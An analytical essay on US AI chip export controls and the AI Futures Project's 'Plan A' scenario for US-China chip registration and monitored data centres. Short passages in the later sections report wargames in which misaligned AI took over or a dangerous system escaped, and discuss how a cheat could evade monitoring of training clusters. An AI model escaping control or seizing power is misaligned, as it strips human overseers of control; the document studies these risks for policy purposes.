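An export licence requires much less than a safety case. The application covers the chips, the buyer and the building, and nobody has to show that models trained there will be safe. A civilian company with good physical security and no military customers could meet every condition and then train a system that it couldn't control. The conditions about American supply are unrelated to safety. The applicant is usually a chip seller, which knows little about what its customer will be training in two years, whereas a safety case comes from the organisation that runs the system. The Bureau estimates that the basic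 application takes about half an hour to complete, and it expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

### The government's share of chip sales

In April 2025, the US administration blocked sales to China of two AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. That August, the companies agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling these chips to China. The Tax Policy Center described the arrangement as effectively an export tax, though neither the companies nor the administration called it that.

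The US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State," and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bans fees for processing export licences. A letter from the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025) cites both. A law professor told Fortune (2025) that the payment for exporting chips to China was clearly not a user fee, which the government may charge for a service, and that he didn't see what else to call it but a tax. The Cato Institute thinks the constitutional objection is weaker for chips shipped directly from a foreign factory to China, because they never leave an American state, but it considers the ban on licence fees a problem wherever the chips ship from.

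In December 2025, Trump announced a 25% share for the faster H200. This time the government used an import tariff, which the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) imposed under a law that lets the president restrict imports for national security. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that the tariff covers a narrow group of chips that aren't intended for use in the United States.

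Chips bound for China are subject to a US import tariff, even though most come from Taiwan, because the licence conditions require them to enter the United States for testing. The National Law Review warns companies to budget for both the licence conditions and the tariff. Importers can often reclaim a tariff when they re-export goods, but the proclamation forbids such refunds for these chips (EY, 2026).

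The tariff has a stronger legal basis than the 15% deal. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a 1976 Supreme Court ruling that the import power behind the tariff also lets the president charge licence fees. Lawfare still argues that the 25% charge is illegal, because only Congress can tax and the 2018 Act bans the fee whatever it is called. Routing the chips through the United States also weakens the defence that Cato described, since they now leave from an American state. heise online's *AI Chips for China* cites a Supreme Court ruling against taxes that directly burden the export process, and a tariff aimed at chips on their way to China could well be such a tax.

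The 25% tax does little to slow China. If sellers add all of it to the price, Chinese buyers with a fixed budget get a fifth fewer chips. Assuming their computing power would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, this delays them by ln(1.25)/ln(2.5) years, or about three months. If Nvidia absorbs the tax, there is no delay. The licence that comes with the tax also gives China access to the H200, which has nearly seven times the total processing performance of the H20. Allowing and taxing H200 sales therefore speeds China up compared with refusing them.

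The tax also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales, since $10 billion of taxable chips would bring in $2.5 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some former officials object to trading security decisions for revenue. The revenue also depends on Beijing accepting the chips. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said China was rejecting the H200.

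### Estimates of smuggling

Smugglers usually buy through intermediaries in countries with looser rules and hide who the final user is. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence. The Financial Times later reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban, which would be about 32,000 chips at roughly $31,000 each.

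The research firm SemiAnalysis has a much higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is enough power for about 1.1 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, or a smaller number of newer chips that use more power. The estimates cover different periods and use different methods, so they don't show how fast smuggling has grown. But if SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, China has obtained more restricted chips than twenty middle-tier countries combined could have bought under the Framework's basic quotas.

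Prosecutors have found only a small part of this. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* describes a federal case involving $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. That is about 5,000 chips, or less than 4% of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for one year. Prosecutors made the case public on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump announced he would allow H200 sales.

The Bureau has few people to catch smugglers. In 2024 it had a budget of about $191 million to police all American exports with both civilian and military uses. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, a major route for diverted chips. Congress is now looking at how officials used these resources. House Democrats have asked for records of the Megaspeed case, a Singapore investigation involving Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

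The November rule is meant to make foreign governments do more of the enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter licensing. This could extend the Bureau's reach with few extra resources, but it would revive the diplomatic disputes that helped to end the Framework.

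### Chips that report their location

Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, recommends more enforcement and more use of technology to support export controls. One such technology is location verification. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

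maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away and can't be in China. A smuggler can delay the response, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it on another device, so the key has to be well protected.

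The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on exported AI chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location verification software that customers could choose to install. This helps honest data centres track their chips, but a smuggler would not install it. If the software were compulsory, it would at least reveal that a chip had stopped responding, and inspectors could then ask the buyer to show them the chip.

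Chinese officials have objected to location checks on chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. If buyers don't believe such denials, location checks could push them towards Huawei, even though a location check based on timing reveals nothing about the data on the chip.

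Location verification also doesn't detect remote use. If a laboratory in Beijing trains a model on chips in Malaysia, verification can still correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia.

### How companies adapted

Nvidia responded to each rule by designing a chip that narrowly complied. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the links and kept the TPP. The 2023 rule dropped the test for links, so Nvidia restored their speed and cut the TPP to just below 2,400, one of the new limits.

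| Chip | Made for | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | general sale | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | China after the 2022 rule | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | general sale | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | China after the 2022 rule | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | China after the 2023 rule | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls. Nvidia's later H20 has only 15% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP) but more memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model can generate answers. A rule meant to restrict training therefore left China with a chip that was good at inference, and reasoning models have since made inference more valuable.

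Buyers also stockpile chips when a government announces or threatens a limit. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared new controls. The October 2023 rule stopped some of those deliveries, but chips that had already arrived could remain in use for years. When the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

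#### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. This was generally legal because the Bureau had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley explains the history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The November rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that will supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 760 H100s. That many chips at 50% utilisation could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about three months, so the exemption is large enough for serious work but too small for training today's frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the Bureau counts linked data centres as one, which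 makes it harder to split a large job among several sites. Data centres that already supply more than the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to do more training at home and run more inference overseas.

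#### Huawei and the Chinese chip industry

The controls also give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Egan puts China's main state semiconductor fund at close to $100 billion, but the United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make advanced chips, which limits what the money can buy. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Each has about four-fifths of an H100's speed, so 200,000 would equal about 160,000 H100s, close to Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024.

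Supporters of selling the H200 argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take revenue from Huawei. Opponents reply that China will build its own chip industry anyway and use the H200s in the meantime. China's reported reluctance to buy them supports the opponents' view of its plans, but also suggests that Beijing expects domestic chips to become good enough.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

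The best evidence that the controls have limited Chinese developers' access to chips comes from the developers themselves. Egan quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Companies also wouldn't pay smugglers or rent distant data centres if they could get enough chips at home. The ninefold American advantage in AI compute is weaker evidence, because American companies have spent far more, so some of the gap would exist without controls.

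Chinese models remain close behind American ones, which is evidence against the controls' effectiveness. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, and it performed about as well. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months. Some critics add that the scarcity of chips pushed Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. Egan replies that R1's efficiency fitted the existing trend, in which the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months, and that reproducing an advance always takes fewer resources than making it first.

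That trend gives a rough idea of the gap to expect. If a Chinese laboratory had to wait for better algorithms to make up for the 3.5-fold compute advantage that Parrack gives a leading American one, it would trail by

8 months × log₂(3.5) ≈ 14 months

The actual gap is about half the expected gap or less, so Chinese developers may be getting outside help. But if the compute requirement halves every four months, which recent evidence makes plausible, the expected gap is only seven months, and outside help isn't needed to explain the actual one.

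Distillation is probably one of the things that help Chinese companies, because it lets them get some of the benefit of an American company's chips without importing any. Egan reports that many people believe DeepSeek learned from OpenAI through distillation or informal conversations among engineers.

If Chinese models depend on copying American ones, the short gap between them doesn't show that chips are unimportant, since Chinese developers might fall further behind without access to American models. But that dependence would also mean that export controls can't hold China back by much while American companies sell access to their best models and can't reliably block distillation. A limit on chips would have more effect on work that can't be copied, such as developing new methods or running millions of AI agents.

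The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI somewhat, though nobody can say by how many months. Their full effect has never been tested, because China could legally buy the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, and could rent faster chips abroad until November 2026.

### Ordinary use and dangerous training

An AI chip does much the same arithmetic whether it is analysing X-rays, recommending videos or training a model that could attack computer networks. The Bureau decides on a licence before the chip is used, so it predicts the danger from the buyer's nationality and the chip's speed, which are both poor guides. When it refuses licences for China, it blocks hospitals as well as weapons laboratories, while an American company can use any number of the same chips for a reckless experiment without asking the Bureau.

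The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for customers, which the Bureau considers less dangerous. But a company can switch a cluster from recommendations to training by loading different software. The rule requires a new licence when that happens, but checking the chip's serial number or location would not reveal the change. Someone would have to check the job logs, code or network traffic inside a foreign data centre, and the company best able to see these is paid by the customer it would have to report.

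## The US–China plan to register chips and license data centres

An export licence covers the sale of a chip, but officials rarely see what the buyer does with it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China trace their existing chips, move them to licensed data centres and inspect each other's sites. In the scenario, companies that train AI in these data centres publish their research, and each government regulates what its own companies train.

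Plan A is a scenario, and nobody has tried any large part of it. Its numbers come from models and judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Lawfare that the plan is a recommendation and assumes the government does what the group advises.

In the story, the deal begins in 2029, when AI is about a year away from automating AI research. The two countries stop new training for about six months while they install monitoring equipment. They then let AI improve gradually until the mid-2030s, when it is about as capable as the best human experts. At that point they stop again and use the AI for safety research. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

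### Tracing the chips

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the search in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. New chips are the easy part. Only a few firms design and make them, so the two governments can order those firms to supply only licensed customers, and can send inspectors to check.

Most existing chips sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces. Officials would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Owners would then move their chips to licensed sites that the other country can audit.

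Alexander reports an estimate that the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo similarly says that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how concentrated the chips are, since nobody has a track record of finding hidden chips on this scale. Smuggling makes the search harder because the sales records end with a false buyer. Kokotajlo thinks smuggling could also prevent a deal, since a Chinese government that doesn't know where its chips are can't prove that it isn't hiding them.

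### What a hidden project could do

The AI Futures Project separately estimated how much compute China could obtain by cheating. If China started diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States carried out its side competently, the group estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. In one branch of the story, China hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. The group calculated how much power the chips would need and how fast research there would go, but its members disagreed about the inputs and still consider the result very uncertain.

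These small percentages amount to many chips. In the scenario, China has about 8% of the world's compute before the deal, so 1.4% of the world total is more than a sixth of China's own stock. The group's median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that spies find them. At 50% utilisation, that many chips would take 22 minutes to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap that Scher and colleagues propose. The Plan A governments can tolerate an undeclared project of this size only because they expect the declared projects to stay far ahead of it.

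The group estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would take about 19 times as long as one that used all of it. Alexander reports that the group itself calculated that a hidden project would take more than a decade.

The margin is smaller when the hidden project is compared with a single company. A project with 1.4% of the world's compute would have about a tenth of OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 and take only about five times as long. It could also copy the research that everyone else has to publish.

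Kokotajlo replies that people who fear small hidden projects should fear the present race even more. If a project with 1% of the compute could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could do it in months. This is a good argument for preferring a deal to no deal, but it doesn't show that the deal would hold.

### Which checks exist already

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount, location and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify now or soon. The more precise checks in Plan A need equipment that engineers are still developing.

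| Check | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Counting chips, measuring power use and visiting sites | possible now |
| Switching chips off and touching them to confirm that they are cold | possible now, but the chips can do no useful work |
| Recording a data centre's traffic and recomputing samples of it | in a pilot |
| Converting existing data centres so that they can serve models but not train them | needs development |
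| Building fully monitored training centres | 6 to 18 months with a crash programme, by Kokotajlo's estimate |

Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one to two years. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that monitoring would then add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

The conversion kits would rely on the fact that training needs fast links, while chips that serve customers mostly send and receive text, which slower links can carry. Suppose inspectors remove the fast links and limit each rack of chips to 10 megabytes a second. Sending one update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would then take 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A cheat could compress the updates and send them less often, so the limit would greatly slow training but not make it impossible.

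Recording the traffic would help catch such a cheat. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose devices on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. Each device computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that passes through. An auditor can later demand the original data, check it against the fingerprint and rerun the computation in a secure facility. If the auditor reruns a random 1% of jobs and the company has falsified 500, the chance of missing them all is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. The auditor still needs a way to recognise training code disguised as something else.

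Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot of this method on one rack of Nvidia H200s. *Fides*, which describes an open-source software version of such a device, cites an Amodo progress report in which most of 17 engineering tasks had not started or were not on track. An estimate of one to two years therefore looks optimistic unless governments soon fund much more of this work.

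### Letting compute grow while restraining algorithms

The Plan A governments allow a huge increase in compute but try to hold back better algorithms. The world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year. Companies must publish their new algorithms, which gives them less reason to look for more. The countries in the deal decide which algorithms are too dangerous to use.

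Kokotajlo prefers this arrangement partly because governments can count chips and, if necessary, destroy them, while nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Algorithms also spread to hidden projects, unlike chips in a guarded building. He suspects that a larger version of a familiar model is less likely to go wrong than a new design that breaks existing safety methods. Developers can also use extra compute for safety. If models with readable reasoning need ten times as much compute, fivefold annual growth in compute makes up the difference in about 17 months.

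### Idle capacity after a failed deal

Tom Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to dry wood stacked near a fire in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. If the deal collapsed, companies could use all of it at once to speed up AI research. Compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's rule,

speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ of the growth in compute)

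which is 25 in 2033 and 625 in 2040. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks or 14 hours.

The rule amounts to raising compute to the power 0.7. Greenblatt's model uses an exponent of 0.45 for research compute, but extra chips could also run more AI researchers, so the combined effect is probably larger than an exponent of 0.45 would give.

Some steps may take a fixed time however many chips a company has, an objection that a reader raised in a comment on the forum copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The last row of the table illustrates this by assuming that a tenth of the year's work can't be sped up.

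| Assumption | Length of a one-year explosion in 2033 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 0.45 | 46 days | 6 days |
| Exponent of 0.7 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Exponent of 0.7, with a tenth of the work at a fixed speed | 50 days | 37 days |

Davidson's most extreme figure assumes almost no fixed delays, but even 50 days would give governments little time to react. A country that broke the deal could also start using all the published algorithms that the others had agreed not to use. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* likewise rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger risk than hidden projects.

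### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

The proposed solution is mutually assured compute destruction. Chips made after the deal would need a regular coded message from the rival country to keep working. The United States would also build its new data centres somewhere like Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own somewhere like Canada. Each side could then destroy the other's new chips without attacking its home territory. Each would keep a stock of chips equal to what it had before the deal, so if the deal collapsed, both would be roughly where they started.

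Davidson worries that a country might not notice a violation or destroy the chips quickly enough, because a delay of days could be fatal. He worries most that it would choose not to destroy them. Fear of retaliation stops nuclear powers from attacking, but under Plan A it would also discourage a country from punishing a cheat, since China would lose its own data centres if it destroyed America's. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

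Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck two economies, and the deal exists because people can't yet trust AI with that kind of power.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo accepts that governments might not carry out the threat. He thinks they would hold back only if the danger seemed moderate, and by then they would have had several extra years to study it. That helps only if they judge the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo thinks the plan is most likely to fail through bad judgement by regulators.

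The plan would also strengthen China. In the scenario, America's lead in compute falls from about 10 to 1 before the deal to less than 2 to 1 in 2040, and published research removes its lead in algorithms. Destroying the new chips would restore the old ratio, but China would keep what it had learned.

### Limiting the supply of chips instead

Davidson leans towards starting with the opposite policy, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories and let algorithms improve slowly. If that deal failed, companies would first have to build the chips, and at the recent growth rate of 2.5 times a year, a hundredfold increase would take five years. Governments could also switch to Plan A's approach later by allowing more chips, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips the economy had come to depend on.

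A limit on chips has its own drawbacks. Better algorithms would leak to hidden projects, and a hidden project with 100,000 chips matters more if the declared stock isn't growing. Developers might also adopt efficient designs whose reasoning nobody can read. Kokotajlo still calls the limit a reasonable alternative. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's launch post, a contributor to the scenario guesses that a similar version could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, and one author ranks it among about five plans that compete with the published one.

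The choice depends on how long a deal would last. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If governments can't tell in advance how long a deal will last, a limit on chips seems the better place to start.

### Who decides what companies may train

The two countries would set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together, but they have no agreed procedure for settling disputes about what is safe. A critic asks in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and doubts that bargaining between powerful countries would lead to wise decisions.

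Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company that develops a way for AI to keep learning on the job, which might defeat existing safety methods. Everyone would see the work in the published logs, including rival companies with a reason to point out the danger. If the Chinese regulator allowed it, the United States could protest or impose tariffs, and would destroy the chips only if the threat seemed extreme. He argues that the plan is still better than the current race, in which outsiders might not learn of the work.

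Publishing the logs would help people find the danger, but it wouldn't make anyone act on it. A commenter in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* points out that officials can see the evidence and still explain it away. The policy researcher Séb Krier, quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, has nearly the opposite complaint, that the plan settles too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. The response rejects this, and the plan settles too little on the central question of what companies may train.

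### Adding a cap or an approval rule

A register of chips and inspected sites would make a cap on training much easier to enforce. A licensed site with 100,000 H100s at 50% utilisation performs about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations a year. If the jobs in its logs add up to only 10²⁷, inspectors can ask what happened to the rest. They could check power readings to see whether the chips were idle, and recompute samples of the logged jobs to see whether they were genuine. The authority would still have to choose the cap and lower it as algorithms improved.

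The plan would give an approval rule a means of enforcement. If assessors rejected a company's safety case, the authority could withdraw the site's licence or have its chips stopped, and the company would have few unregistered chips to use instead. But the register contains no evidence that a model is safe, so assessors would have to get that from the published research and their own tests. The two countries would also need a common standard of proof to accept each other's decisions.

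Kokotajlo's group has run about ten exercises in which players start from an agreement like Plan A. One version limited compute but didn't require companies to publish what they did with it. Safety research advanced little because few people could work with the AI systems. A new American government then removed the limit, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls this happening about twice. A role-playing game is weak evidence about real governments, but it illustrates how a cap can delay AI development for years without making it safer when it resumes.

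### Surveillance and concentration of power

Many readers objected that tracking every AI chip would require a surveillance state. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that governments already regulate medicines such as Xanax similarly. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and most other people hardly notice. American export rules from January 2026 already require some chip buyers to screen their customers and secure their buildings.

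The plan would not cover consumer devices at first. An H100 costs about $40,000, and the authors estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, governments might tax them or require them to use chips that can't train AI.

The comparison with medicines is limited, because no drug regulator gives a foreign rival the power to shut down its country's factories. Alexander also concedes a real loss of freedom, because the two governments would ban new open-weight models after 2030. Companies would publish their methods instead, so that others with enough chips could build comparable models.

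The authors expect this to spread power more widely than the present race does. They propose no global regulator and predict that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. But Alexander fears that a government might adopt the ban on open weights and leave out the duty to publish. Companies and officials would then have more control over AI than they do now, and the public would know less about how they used it.

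### Powerful AI on a few chips

A commenter on the launch post fears researchers will publish an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous AI can run on modest hardware. The commenter would require security clearances for advanced research and punish people who share it without permission. The AI Futures Project is open to tighter restrictions but thinks secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks. Another commenter points out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, either could still run it secretly, so secrecy would not make the deal easier to verify.

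A reader who defends the plan estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Barnett's catalogue of innovations developed with little compute gives some reason to doubt this. But it may still take a lot of compute to build a powerful AI with those innovations, and most of them were used in very large training runs.

Alexander accepts that the deal would stop working once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI. He wants the countries to finish the safety research within a decade or two, before that happens.

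### Would either government agree?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%. He estimates roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. The United States may not want to slow down while it leads, and Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably believe time is on their side. He expects them to become more interested if they conclude they can't catch up.

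Governments can change their minds quickly. Kokotajlo cites the Trump administration, which went from opposing AI regulation to blocking one of Anthropic's models. The group ran roughly 100 exercises, most of which started without a deal. Players representing the US and China often agreed to shut AI down, but usually after a dangerous system had escaped.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, for example by limiting research and training to 20% of their compute, and then ask China to do the same. He expects this to slow American progress by perhaps 25 to 50%, and to slow Chinese companies too because they copy so much American work. He also wants governments to tell companies now that they may require monitoring equipment in future data centres. A site built without it might have to shut down when a deal began and stay closed until engineers had converted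 it.
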